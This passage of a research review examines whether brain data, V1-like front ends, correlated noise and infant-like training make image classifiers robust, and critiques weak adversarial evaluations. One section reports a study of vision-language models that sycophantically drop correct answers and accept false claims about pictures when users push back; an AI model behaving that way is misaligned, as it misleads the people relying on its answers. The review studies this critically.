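Li and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs and tested it on pictures with added random noise. At the highest noise level, a network trained without regularisation classified about 20% of the pictures correctly, and the neurally regularised network about 50%. The neurally regularised network was slightly less accurate on clean pictures. Increasing λ made the network steadily more resistant to noise.

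The group also ran two controls. In one, it shuffled the table of similarities, so the target no longer reflected which pictures evoked similar responses in the mouse's brain. In the other, it took the similarities from an artificial network whose responses resemble those of V1. Both controls made the classifier more resistant to noise, but less so than the mouse data did.

The gain against adversarial attacks was much smaller. For each of 1,000 pictures, the researchers looked for the smallest change that would make the network give a wrong label, measured by the largest change to any pixel. The median was 0.0025 of the brightness range without regularisation, 0.0028 with the similarities from the artificial network, 0.0030 with shuffled similarities and 0.0034 with the mouse data. More than half of the improvement therefore appeared even with the shuffled target. A digital photograph usually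 stores brightness in 256 levels, and one level is about 0.0039 of the range, so an attacker could typically fool even the best of these networks by changing each pixel by less than one level. (Adversarial training reached 0.029.)

Safarani's group tested something closer to everyday distribution shift, using 14 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and snow, at five levels of severity each. For each kind, they divided their network's accuracy by that of a network trained only on labels, then averaged the 14 ratios. The average was the 118% mentioned above. If the label-only network recognised 20% of the blurred pictures, a ratio of 118% would mean that their network recognised 23.6%.

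The monkey data helped with nine of the 14 corruptions. The improvements were mostly in noise, blur and digital artefacts, with none for weather effects. With shuffled responses, the score was 98%, so here the gain did depend on the link between pictures and responses. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 49.3% to 46.3%.

To find the most the method could achieve, the same group replaced the monkeys with a network whose early layers had been trained on the corruptions. A student network learned to predict neural responses simulated from this teacher's activity on clean pictures. In most cases, the student became almost as robust as the teacher without training on any corrupted pictures, which agrees with the MNIST-1D simulation by Mineault's group. The monkeys' recorded neurons transferred less robustness. This could mean that the responses of 458 V1 neurons contain too little information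 about robustness, or that the twin failed to capture that information.

Pirlot's group also wanted to improve ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the best setting raised a small network's accuracy from 47.4% to 52.3%. An earlier project by Federer and colleagues, which matched similarities using the same kind of monkey data, had reached 49.5%. But with shuffled recordings, Pirlot's network came within 0.4 percentage points of the result with correctly matched ones. Most of the accuracy gain therefore didn't depend on how the monkeys' neurons responded to particular pictures.

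The network trained on correctly matched recordings resisted moderate attacks better than the one trained on shuffled recordings, although the two had nearly the same clean accuracy. The attacks used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel once in the direction that increases the network's error. This is a weak test because stronger attacks repeat the step many times and recalculate the direction each time.

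The benefit also shrank when Pirlot and colleagues used ResNet-50, a larger and better classifier. Accuracy rose only from 68.1% to 68.6%, and larger values of λ made it worse. The recordings may have supplied something that the larger network had already learned from the labels.

### Does a higher visual area give more robustness?

If each stage of the ventral visual stream makes representations more stable, a network should gain more from imitating a later area. Shao's group tested this with fMRI recordings from the Natural Scenes Dataset. For each of seven areas, from V1 to the temporal-occipital region (TO), they trained a network to predict one person's responses to about 8,900 photographs. They then trained seven classifiers to sort ImageNet pictures into 50 categories. Each classifier learned at the same time to predict the responses of a different area.

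The researchers attacked the classifiers with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly makes small changes to an image to cause errors while keeping the total change within a limit. The classifiers guided by V1 and V2 resisted about equally well, and the one guided by V4 did better. Guidance by the three areas after V4 improved resistance further, with TO giving the largest improvement. The order was the same under four other attacks and on CIFAR-100, although the gains on CIFAR-100 were smaller. The order also held when the researchers reused the networks' features to write captions. Data from three other people produced a similar order.

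Four control networks helped to isolate the cause:

- One had no neural term in its loss.
- One imitated an untrained response predictor with random weights.
- Two imitated properly trained predictors of V1 and TO, but each predictor received a different picture from the one the classifier was working on.

All four were about equally vulnerable. This is a cleaner result than Li's, where the shuffled target helped, but the two studies shuffled differently. Li's network could learn a fixed table of similarities, even a meaningless one. Shao's network seems to have received a new mismatched picture each time, in which case it could do no better than predict the average response.

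The ranking of the areas is harder to interpret than the controls. TO had the clearest fMRI signal of the seven areas and the most accurate predictor, so it may have given the best guidance simply because its data were better, as Shao and colleagues acknowledge. TO is also known mainly for processing motion, so its top ranking in a test of recognising still pictures is surprising.

A second complication is that all seven areas guided the same layer, which comes after the network averages its features over the whole picture. This averaging removes the precise edge locations that V1 encodes, so guidance from V1 might have helped more if applied to an early layer. A fairer comparison would use each area to guide the layer that predicts it best, and add noise to the TO data until all areas were equally predictable.

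*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, a later paper using the same approach, again found that neural guidance improves adversarial robustness, and investigated whether a preference for coarse detail explains the improvement. Guidance from monkey IT data has had similar effects. According to Guo and colleagues, Dapello's 2023 project used these data to make a network more robust to white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the weights, and to bring its pattern of errors closer to people's.

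### Small gains from human EEG

Guo's group used EEG recordings from ten people who had viewed 16,540 photographs of objects four times each. They trained versions of ResNet-50 both to name the object in a photograph and to predict the voltages at 17 electrodes at the back of the head during the second around the photograph's appearance. They trained 720 networks, one for each combination of 24 designs, ten people and three random starting points.

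Networks that predicted the EEG better also gained more robustness. The correlation was between 0.53 and 0.61 for three kinds of attack, and was highest for EEG signals from about 90 to 140 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Signals from electrodes over the earliest visual areas were the easiest to predict, but robustness correlated more strongly with prediction accuracy for electrodes slightly further forward, which record later stages of visual processing. This agrees with Shao's order of areas.

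The 720 networks differed in design as well as in how accurately they predicted EEG, and designs that combined features from the last two blocks did well on both EEG prediction and robustness. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect good design rather than a benefit from brain data. Shuffled and random EEG also made the networks somewhat more robust. In the most robust design, real EEG helped more than either, but the researchers call the gains modest.

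Researchers have also used brain data for tasks other than object recognition. Guo and colleagues mention work that aligned a network with human fMRI and improved its recognition of emotions in videos. This improvement doesn't show that the network performs better on unfamiliar or manipulated inputs.

### Networks trained on neural data alone

All of these classifiers learned from both labels and neural data. A network could use some of its features to match the neural data and still rely on other, brittle features to classify the pictures. Training only on neural data would remove the labels as a source of features. The 2024 roadmap pointed out that nobody had trained a network this way at scale and then tested it with adversarial attacks.

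The Enigma Project's OmniMouse models have since reached the necessary scale, but their main results measure how well they predict neural activity and behaviour, so the roadmap's question remains open. An experiment could freeze such a model, train a linear classifier on its features using a modest number of labels, and run adversarial attacks on the combined system. The system would have to be compared with an ordinary network that is equally accurate on clean pictures, because features from mouse visual cortex might not be good enough for difficult categories.

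### Building V1 into the front of a network

Neuroscientists know enough about the primary visual cortex (V1) to approximate it fairly well. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) noticed that networks with a layer resembling macaque V1 were more robust to adversarial attacks. To test whether adding such a layer would make a network robust, they put an approximation of V1 at the front of standard image classifiers in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, and called the resulting networks VOneNets.

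The front end first passes the picture through a bank of Gabor filters, each of which detects a small patch of stripes with a particular angle and spacing. The filters' outputs then go to simulated simple and complex cells. Simple cells respond only when light and dark stripes fall in the right places, while complex cells still respond when the stripes shift slightly. Finally, the front end adds random noise that grows with the strength of the response, as it does in real neurons.

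A complex cell gets its tolerance by combining two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. If a striped pattern shifts by an angle θ within its cycle, the two filters respond with cos θ and sin θ. A simple cell using the first filter outputs max(0, cos θ), which falls from 1 to 0 when the pattern moves by a quarter of a cycle. The complex cell outputs

√(cos²θ + sin²θ) = 1,

so its response stays the same wherever the stripes fall.

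The front end has 256 channels of each kind, with angles, stripe widths and filter sizes drawn at random from the ranges measured in V1. Its weights stay fixed while training adjusts the layers behind it. On a benchmark combining white-box attacks with common image corruptions, VOneNets scored 18% higher than the same classifiers without the front end and 3% higher than the best existing defences. All three parts of the front end contributed to the gain.

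This experiment tests a mechanism more directly than neural regularisation does, because researchers can change one part of the front end and see what happens. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) reports such a test on small photographs. Robustness to corruptions fell by 8.7% in relative terms when the researchers drew the filters' properties evenly from the whole range instead of in the proportions found in V1. The benefit therefore depends partly on having V1-like filters in the right proportions.

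The approach also works for earlier stages of vision. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) adds a model of the processing that happens before signals reach the cortex. Its versions for small photographs left out the random noise.

Building a later visual area into a network is much harder, because no one can write down equations for IT as they can for V1. Safarani's group argues that learning from recordings is more flexible for this reason. The group also points out that VOneNets, like its own networks, did less well on weather effects than on other corruptions. Two different ways of copying V1 have a similar weakness, which suggests that V1 itself may not provide what a network needs to recognise things through snow or fog.

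### Noise with the right shape

Cortical responses to the same picture vary from one showing to the next, and these variations are often correlated between neurons. The variations might be just a nuisance, or they could help the brain learn which changes in its activity to ignore, if they lie mostly in directions that don't matter for the task.

Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tested this idea on a small image classifier, using the tiny greyscale pictures of clothes in Fashion-MNIST. They trained the classifier normally, then showed it clean pictures and altered versions of them, such as attacked or blurred ones. They recorded how each alteration changed the activity in the second layer and calculated the covariance of these changes, which describes how much each unit varies and which units vary together. They then froze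 the layers up to that point, added noise with the same covariance and retrained the later layers on clean pictures.

An example with two units shows why the correlations matter. Suppose attacks always raise both units by 1 or lower both by 1. Noise with the full covariance also moves the two units together, so the later layers learn to ignore this kind of change. Noise with the same variance in each unit but no correlation puts half its variance into raising one unit while lowering the other. The attacks never cause that kind of change, and the network might need it to tell a shirt from a coat.

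The researchers compared three kinds of noise with the same total variance. The table gives the percentage of altered pictures that the classifier labelled correctly.

| Alteration | Full covariance | Different variance for each unit, no correlations | Equal variance, no correlations | No noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoPGD, a white-box attack | 33 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Square, an attack without access to the weights | 75 | 71 | 59 | 6 |
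| Motion blur | 64 | 29 | 29 | 30 |
| Rotation | 63 | 31 | 30 | 28 |
| Elastic distortion | 77 | 79 | 79 | 79 |

The correlations helped a lot against white-box attacks, blur and rotation. They helped little against the Square attack, where almost any noise was a good defence, and not at all against elastic distortion. Their benefit also depended on the layer, and in the first layer, noise without correlations protected better against a moderate AutoPGD attack than noise with the full covariance (56% compared with 49%).

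For the results in the table, the researchers shaped the noise using the same kind of alteration that they tested. Noise shaped by one white-box attack worked about equally well against the others, but noise shaped by rotation or motion blur helped little against other natural changes. A developer would therefore need to know in advance which changes to expect, and robust generalisation is supposed to remove that need.

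The method takes the idea of correlated noise from the brain but uses no brain measurements. It computes the noise covariance from the artificial network's own responses to altered pictures, so it needs examples of attacks, as does adversarial training, which protected the network better. The experiment shows that correlated noise can make a network robust, but not whether noise in the cortex has a suitable shape. A brain would also have to acquire that shape without being shown matched pairs of clean and altered pictures.

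### Dynamics that forget

Timing is another property that most artificial networks lack. A real neuron accumulates input over time and its voltage leaks away, so brief disturbances have little lasting effect. In *Constraint Breeds Generalization*, Chen (2025) argues that this leak makes networks discard passing noise and keep what is stable. Chen tested this with spiking networks, whose units accumulate input, leak and fire like simple neurons.

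Chen trained a network to balance a pole on a cart, then tested it under more difficult physical conditions without further training. He converted each input into the motion of an oscillator with adjustable damping. The gap between performance in the familiar and unfamiliar conditions was 38.6 with light damping, 53.1 with heavy damping, 87.6 when the oscillator amplified differences instead of damping them, and 112.9 for an ordinary network without spikes.

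The tasks are very small, and the oscillator does not model any particular neuron. But the experiment concerns physical action under changed conditions, where current AI systems are weak and where none of the visual cortex work described above has been tried.

### Raising a network on an infant's eyesight

Researchers can change the images a network is trained on instead of the network itself. Newborns see a blurred world with little contrast or colour, and their vision takes years to mature. Standard training uses sharp, colourful photographs from the start. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tested whether this difference helps make artificial vision fragile.

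They collected published measurements of eyesight from birth to age 25 and fitted a curve to each of three abilities. The network's simulated age increases during training, by two months for each pass through the data in their main version. Every training picture goes through three transformations that depend on this age.

The first is blur. For a picture w pixels wide and an acuity x, the width of the blur in pixels is

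σ = 4 × (20/600) × w / (100x).

An acuity of 20/600 means seeing at 20 feet what a person with normal vision can see at 600 feet. For a picture 224 pixels wide, this gives a blur of about 9 pixels. At normal adult acuity, where x = 1, the blur is 0.3 pixels.

Contrast is more complicated. The researchers split each picture into wave patterns of different frequencies and delete every pattern whose power is below the threshold

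T = P_max × β(1 − C) / max(t/m, 1).

P_max is the power of the strongest pattern, C is the contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1, t is the age in months, and β and m are adjustable settings. If β is 0.0001 and C is 0, the picture loses every pattern with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power. When C is 0.9 and t is twice m, this threshold is 20 times lower. For colour, each picture is a mixture of its greyscale and full-colour versions, and the share of full colour rises with age.

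The tests used ordinary sharp photographs and altered versions of them. Under the hardest PGD attack, accuracy rose from 11% with standard training to 39% with the developmental schedule. Under the one-step attack that Pirlot used, it rose from 17% to 40%. At high levels of noise, blur and bad weather, the network trained on the developmental schedule was about twice as accurate as the one with standard training. The gain on blur is unsurprising because blur was part of the training, but the network had seen no adversarial examples. It also improved on weather effects, where both ways of copying V1 did poorly.

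Lu's group links these gains to a greater reliance on shape. In a standard test, a network is shown pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as an aeroplane with the texture of elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of choices that match the shape, out of all choices that match either the shape or the texture. Adults score about 0.96. After training on 1.5 million photographs, a standard ResNet-50 scored 0.34 and the main developmental version scored 0.83, though the developmental version's accuracy on ordinary pictures was 4.3 percentage points lower. A version with a faster schedule scored 0.70 and was slightly more accurate than the standard network (65.0% compared with 63.0%). The schedule also raised shape bias in eight other architectures.

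A high score on the usual test of shape bias can be misleading, so the researchers added a harder test. It uses scenes whose elements form a simple shape, such as a large outline made up of parts of a landscape. A standard network identified the shape 8.7% of the time, and a network trained on artificially stylised pictures 14.3%, even though such training produces a high score on the usual test. The developmental version most strongly geared to shape did best, at 36.2%, but still missed most of the shapes.

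Earlier work had concentrated on blur, but training networks with blur alone raised their shape bias only from 0.34 to 0.41. Limited contrast sensitivity alone raised it to 0.73, and all three transformations together raised it to 0.85. Limited contrast sensitivity was also the main contributor to robustness against attacks and most corruptions. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong wave patterns mostly carry an object's overall structure and weak ones mostly carry texture, so deleting the weak ones early on would force a network to learn from shape.

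If this explanation is right, the benefit may come from removing weak patterns, whether or not the schedule accurately imitates an infant's development. The researchers describe the schedule as only an approximation of what infants see. To test whether the order matters, they presented the same range of transformations in random order. The network still became more shape-biased than a standard one, but less so than with the natural order, particularly after the first 20 simulated months. That comparison measured shape choices, so it doesn't establish how much the resistance to adversarial attacks depends on the order.

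## Checking that a robustness gain is real and comes from the brain

A network trained on brain data can score better on a robustness test for reasons that have little to do with the brain. The attack used in the test may have been too weak to expose the network's mistakes, or a training target without brain data might have worked just as well. Researchers have run into both problems and some less obvious ones.

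### Robust, or only hard to attack?

A network's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures it labels correctly no matter which permitted change an attacker makes. On CIFAR-10, an attacker may usually change each of a picture's 3,072 values by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, which allows too many combinations to try them all. Researchers instead run a few strong attacks and count the pictures on which all of them fail. As *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* points out, this gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where these failed.

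Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the picture increases the network's error fastest. A defence can make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples, which researchers call gradient masking. Suppose a network answers "dog" whenever a score is zero or higher, the score for a picture is 0.02, and an attacker can lower it by up to 0.03. Normally the attacker follows the slope down and succeeds. If the network rounds the score to the nearest hundredth, the score becomes flat almost everywhere and the attacker has no slope to follow, even though lowering the original score by 0.03 would still change the answer. An adaptive attack, which is designed for a particular defence, would calculate the slope without the rounding, use it to alter the picture, and then test the altered picture on the complete network.

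Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defence inspired partly by human vision. Our eyes constantly make tiny movements called microsaccades, which shift the image on the retina. These movements are usually thought to stop the image from fading, but Fort and Lakshminarayanan suspected that they also make vision more robust. Their classifier received four versions of each picture at once, at resolutions from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, with random noise, shifts and changes of contrast and colour. It also combined predictions from several layers, because an attack that changes the last layer's prediction from dog to car often leaves the predictions from earlier layers at dog. The combining rule, CrossMax, prevents a badly wrong prediction from one layer from determining the final answer.

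This classifier reached about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, without adversarial training. That was close to the best adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and better than them on CIFAR-100. The changes that attacks produced also made sense to people. For example, an attack aimed at "cat" produced cat-like features.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the same classifier with the published code and found severe gradient masking. In one test, they replaced the network's last layer with one trained so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack should then have succeeded every time, but it did so only 60% of the time. They then built an adaptive attack in stages. The table gives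 the percentage of pictures that the classifier still labelled correctly.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Also replacing CrossMax with a plain average while designing the attack | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Also averaging the gradient over the classifier's random changes | 27.5 | 19.5 |
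| Also tuning the attack's steps and loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came when the attack ignored CrossMax, much as the attacker in the example ignores the rounding. These figures come from only 100 test pictures per dataset, but the fall is far larger than the sampling error. Zhang's group could not test Fort and Lakshminarayanan's adversarially trained version because it was not public.

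The human-looking changes were poor evidence of robustness. Many robust networks produce them, but so did this classifier, which was not very robust.

Attacks need checking as well. In an earlier version of the re-evaluation, Fort found a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered pictures and measuring the changes with a separate program.

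Gradient masking can also distort the standard rankings. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists a method called MeanSparse that adds an operation to an already robust network. With AutoAttack, the combination's robust accuracy was 75.28%, which would have been a record. An adaptive attack lowered this to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the network without the added operation.

Many brain-inspired defences, including the V1 front end of VOneNets, use random noise, and an attack on such a network has to average the gradient over many random draws. One-step attacks like the one Pirlot's group used are too weak to rule out gradient masking. Li and colleagues tested the gain from their mouse data more carefully, using several attacks with many settings. Some of these attacks could change a few pixels by any amount, and they worked equally well on the regularised and ordinary networks. They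 would probably have worked less well on the regularised network if its gradient had been masked. The gain from the mouse data is therefore probably real, but it did not extend to these few-pixel attacks.

### The size of the gain beside adversarial training

With the mouse data, the median smallest change that fooled Li's network rose from 0.0025 to 0.0034 of the brightness range, compared with 0.029 for the best defence of 2019, which used adversarial training. The mouse data therefore closed

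(0.0034 − 0.0025) / (0.029 − 0.0025) ≈ 3.4%

of the gap between no defence and the best one. The improvement over the undefended network was 36%, which sounds much better, and that is why a comparison with an undefended network alone can mislead.

This comparison favours the adversarially trained network, because it was trained against exactly this type of change, and such networks do worse on types they were not trained against. Li's group also expected neural regularisation to help in other ways, such as learning from few examples, and suggested combining it with adversarial training. But the standard limit of 8/255 (about 0.031) is roughly nine times the change that typically makes the mouse-regularised network misclassify an image, so that network would probably score close to zero on the leaderboard's test.

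Adversarial training has improved a lot since then. On CIFAR-10, the earliest well-known version, from 2018, has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on RobustBench, and the best entry has 73.71%. The best CIFAR-100 entry has 42.66%. Progress has slowed, or at least moved elsewhere. The CIFAR-10 record dates from 2024 and was still first according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), and *VanillaBench* (2026) found no network newer than 2024 among the 98 robust ones on that list. A leaderboard includes only submitted networks, so better ones may exist.

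The record belongs to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who also estimated how far adversarial training can go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial pictures, then fitted the loss under attack with

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, while E remains however large they get. Converted into accuracy, E corresponds to a ceiling of about 90%, even with unlimited computing power and perfect artificial pictures.

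Getting near that ceiling would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of 2024. The record network took somewhat more than 10²¹, so this estimate extrapolates the curve by a factor of nearly a billion, and the exact figure is unreliable. It is safer to conclude that making adversarially trained networks as robust as people through computing power alone would take vastly more computation than the record network used, even on tiny photographs. Bartoldson's group calls for better algorithms and architectures. A brain-derived method could be valuable if it added even a few percentage points to the best adversarially trained network, but Li's experiment doesn't show whether it would.

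### Replacing the brain data with pixels

Li's network learned to represent two pictures similarly if a digital twin of a mouse's V1 predicted similar responses to them. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, found that much of this similarity information can be calculated from the pictures alone. They subtracted each picture's average brightness from its pixel values, then calculated the cosine between the two pictures' values. These pixel similarities had a correlation of 0.83 with the V1 similarities.

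Using the pixel similarities as the training target helped against random noise and against one attack that sees only the network's answers. It did not help against adversarial examples made on another network. The researchers then simplified the target with a threshold T, usually 0.8:

- If the pixel similarity is above T, the target is 1.
- If it is below −T, the target is −1.
- Otherwise, the target is 0.

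Two nearly identical pictures with a similarity of 0.9 thus get a target of 1, and two with a similarity of 0.5 get 0, as if they had nothing in common. With this target, the network was about as robust as Li's in all three tests. Neither method protected against SimBA, an attack that changes a picture one component at a time and keeps the changes that lower the network's confidence. A few hundred to a few thousand pictures were enough for a useful gain.

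This is probably because training on the target makes the network's early layers respond in almost the same way to pictures that differ only slightly in their pixels, and small attacks create such differences. Training on mouse V1 responses seems to have the same effect less directly.

Attias and colleagues did not use white-box attacks, so their method might give less robustness than the mouse data under a stronger test. They also chose the threshold partly by checking which values made the network more robust. And they had a target to simplify only because Li's group had recorded the mice. Even so, the pictures themselves can apparently provide the robustness that Li reported.

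This is compatible with the shuffled-data controls, although they seemed to show that brain data matter. In Li's experiment, the correctly matched target worked better than the shuffled one, and in the 2024 fMRI experiment by Shao's group, mismatched targets did not help at all. But shuffling destroys all the information in the target about which pictures resemble each other. If the network then loses its robustness, that information was important, but it might not have to come from a brain. To test whether it does, researchers have to supply similar information from another source, as Attias's group did.

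Whether pixel similarities can replace brain data may also depend on the brain area. V1's similarities stay close to those of the pixels, but areas that respond to whole objects can respond similarly to two photographs of a dog even if their pixels are very different. Pixel similarities would probably be a poor substitute for these areas, which gave the largest gains in Shao's fMRI experiment. One could test this by training one network on pixel similarities, another on V1 and a third on the temporal-occipital region (TO), which helped most, and comparing them under the same white-box attacks. If pixels could replace V1 but not TO, that would explain both sets of results.

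Targets other than pixels, such as categories, captions or the activity of another network, might also substitute for TO. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, report that giving a network only the coarse geometry of human representations reproduces the general pattern of the gains. That geometry came from people, but geometry this simple might also be available from other sources.

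### From correlation to cause: the spatial-frequency experiment

If brain data do make a network more robust, researchers would still like to know which property of the network is responsible, because they could then build that property in directly. Shao's 2026 paper is mainly about one popular candidate, spatial frequency, and is a good example of how to test such an idea.

Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low spatial frequencies are broad waves that carry the overall layout, and high ones carry fine detail. Networks regularised with brain data tend to rely more on low frequencies, and so did Attias's pixel-trained networks. Some researchers therefore proposed that brain data improve robustness by making a network rely less on fine detail that is easily disrupted.

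People rely mainly on a narrow middle band of spatial frequencies to recognise objects, from 28 to 56 cycles across the picture in Shao's experiments. Noise in this "human channel" badly impairs recognition, while noise elsewhere has little effect. Earlier experiments had blurred pictures to encourage networks to use low frequencies, but blur leaves part of the middle band intact, so the gains could have come from either the low frequencies or the middle band.

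Shao and colleagues began with the networks from their 2024 experiment, seven guided by different brain areas and four controls. To find out which frequencies each network relied on, they attacked it and measured how the attack noise was distributed across frequencies. The amount of noise is limited, so an attack should concentrate it on the frequencies the network is most sensitive to.

| Frequency band (cycles per picture) | Rank correlation between reliance on the band and robustness |
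| --- | --- |
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (the human channel) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

With a correlation of 0.98, ranking the networks by their reliance on the human channel gives almost the same order as ranking them by robustness. The pattern held for other attacks and attack strengths. Many researchers would have stopped here and concluded that brain data make networks robust by directing them to the band that people use.

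The researchers instead trained new networks, without brain data, to rely on chosen bands. In 30% or 50% of the training pictures, they scrambled the positions of the waves outside the chosen band. This keeps each wave's strength but destroys the shapes the waves form together, so only the chosen band still carries useful information. For one set of networks, they left the human channel intact, and for another, only frequencies below 3.5 cycles. For two more sets, they used low-frequency filters from earlier studies, which also preserve part of the human channel.

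If the human channel was responsible, the networks trained to use it should have been the most robust, followed by those that kept part of it. If low frequencies were responsible, the human channel alone should have had little effect. In both cases, scrambling more of the pictures should have made the effect stronger.

Networks trained towards the human channel became less robust than ordinary ones, and the stronger version of this training reduced robustness further. Networks trained towards low frequencies were as robust as ordinary ones or slightly more so. The brain-guided networks relied more on both bands, so the researchers also trained networks towards both together, and these were again less robust than ordinary ones.

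The disappointing results could have come from a failed manipulation, so Shao's group repeated the attack-noise measurement on the new networks and confirmed that the networks had come to rely more on the intended bands. The group also did the reverse experiment, scrambling only the human channel. Robustness fell, but it fell further when they scrambled only the lowest frequencies, so the human channel is not especially necessary either.

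The shift towards low frequencies may explain part of the brain-guided networks' robustness gain, but probably not most of it. The networks trained towards low frequencies shifted much further in that direction than the brain-guided networks, but gained only a little robustness. If the shift were the main cause, a larger shift should have brought at least as large a gain. The representations of these low-frequency networks were also hardly closer to those of human V1, V4 or TO than an ordinary network's.

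Shao's group concludes that the change in frequencies is mostly a by-product. Brain data may teach a network which features to extract, and those features happen to lie in certain frequency bands. Steering a network toward those bands does not teach it which features to extract from them.

This conclusion has limits. Scrambled pictures look strange, and training on them could harm a network in ways that hide a benefit of the right band. The method also pushes the whole network towards one band, whereas neurons in a single brain area prefer many frequencies. The experiment still rules out the idea that relying on the same frequencies as people is enough to make a network robust.

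Alternatively, the researchers suggest that brain guidance helps by making the manifold for each category more compact and easier to separate from the others. Brain-guided networks do have such manifolds, but that is again a correlation. To test this explanation in the same way, someone would need to give a network compact manifolds without using brain data and then attack it.

### Brain alignment and sycophancy in twelve models

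Intervening takes work, so many studies compare existing models and look for a correlation. In *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this for a different kind of robustness. Vision-language models answer questions about pictures, and some are sycophantic, meaning they give up a correct answer when a user disagrees. The researchers asked whether models that see more like people are less sycophantic.

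They tested 12 open models with between 256 million and 10 billion parameters. They used linear predictivity to measure how well each model's image-processing part predicted fMRI responses in eight people. They then presented 6,400 false claims about photographs, such as that a visible dog isn't there, and pressed the model again if it disagreed. Depending on the model, it ended up accepting between 3.7% and 99.5% of the claims.

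Across the whole visual cortex, the correlation between brain alignment and sycophancy was −0.26, which is not statistically significant. For the early visual areas alone, it was −0.44, and the paper's title says that alignment with these areas "shields" models from manipulation.

The evidence for this is weak. The early areas were one of six sets of regions, and their result had a p-value of 0.071 even in a test that counted only negative correlations. A bootstrap interval, from −0.74 to −0.03, barely excluded zero. A correlation of this size would need about 21 independent models to reach ordinary significance in a two-sided test. The researchers also calculated 30 correlations between sets of regions and types of false claim. One had a p-value below 0.05, but one or two such results would be expected by chance in 30 tests, and it was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

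Shah and colleagues stress that the correlation stayed negative whichever of the 12 models they left out, and put the probability of this happening by chance below one in a thousand. That probability would be right for 12 separate experiments, but any two of these 11-model subsets share ten models. If the full set has a moderate negative correlation, most of the subsets will too.

Individual models fit the pattern poorly. Qwen2-VL-2B had the highest alignment with early visual cortex but still accepted 73% of the false claims. Two versions of SmolVLM had fairly similar alignment, 0.33 and 0.35, but one accepted 98.6% of the claims and the other 3.7%. Three models accepted exactly 80.7% of the claims at the first attempt, which looks more like a fixed response pattern or a scoring quirk than a judgement about the pictures. Because every claim was false, a model that rejected them all would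 get a perfect score without using the pictures.

The models also differ in architecture, training data and the tuning of their language component, any of which could affect sycophancy. Shah's group acknowledges that the design is correlational and rightly proposes, as a next step, training a model's image component to match early visual cortex and seeing whether sycophancy falls. Shao's human channel failed that kind of test despite a correlation of 0.98 with robustness, so a correlation of −0.44 across a dozen assorted models is weak evidence of a causal link.

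### How robust are neurons and people?

All this work assumes that brains resist adversarial attacks. The usual evidence is that changes designed to fool networks don't fool people. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because an attacker designs the changes using the network's own gradient, and nobody can calculate a person's gradient. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* describes networks as far less robust than human vision, but qualifies this by adding that at least the changes that fool networks do not fool people.

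*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) reports a more direct test on neurons in monkey IT. The researchers used a model of the monkey's visual system to design small changes to pictures that should alter a neural site's response as much as possible. They showed the altered pictures to the monkey, recorded the response and repeated the process to improve the changes. This gives a lower bound on how sensitive the neurons are, because a better model might find changes with a larger effect.

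The recorded neurons were not clearly more robust than the units of adversarially trained networks. Stronger attacks would only lower the neurons' measured robustness. Cowley's experiments on V4 support this finding, since small, targeted changes to photographs had large effects there too.

If single neurons in IT are this sensitive, a network that learns to imitate them individually may not become more robust than adversarial training would make it. As with V4, the monkey could still be robust if later areas combine many neurons. Suppose a later area averages 100 neurons that are equally sensitive to small image changes, but each to a different pattern of change, with the patterns at right angles to one another. A change of fixed total size can then move the average by at most 1/√100, or a tenth, as much as it could move a single neuron's response. Artificial networks also combine many units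 and remain fragile, so combining neurons can't be the whole explanation. But the possibility is a reason to record many neurons at once and attack what they jointly encode, such as whether the picture shows a dog.

There is less evidence from human brains. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* describes attacks on models of the human brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. The changes to the images were too small for people to notice in a pilot experiment. Nobody knows how such changes affect the real brain areas, according to the paper.

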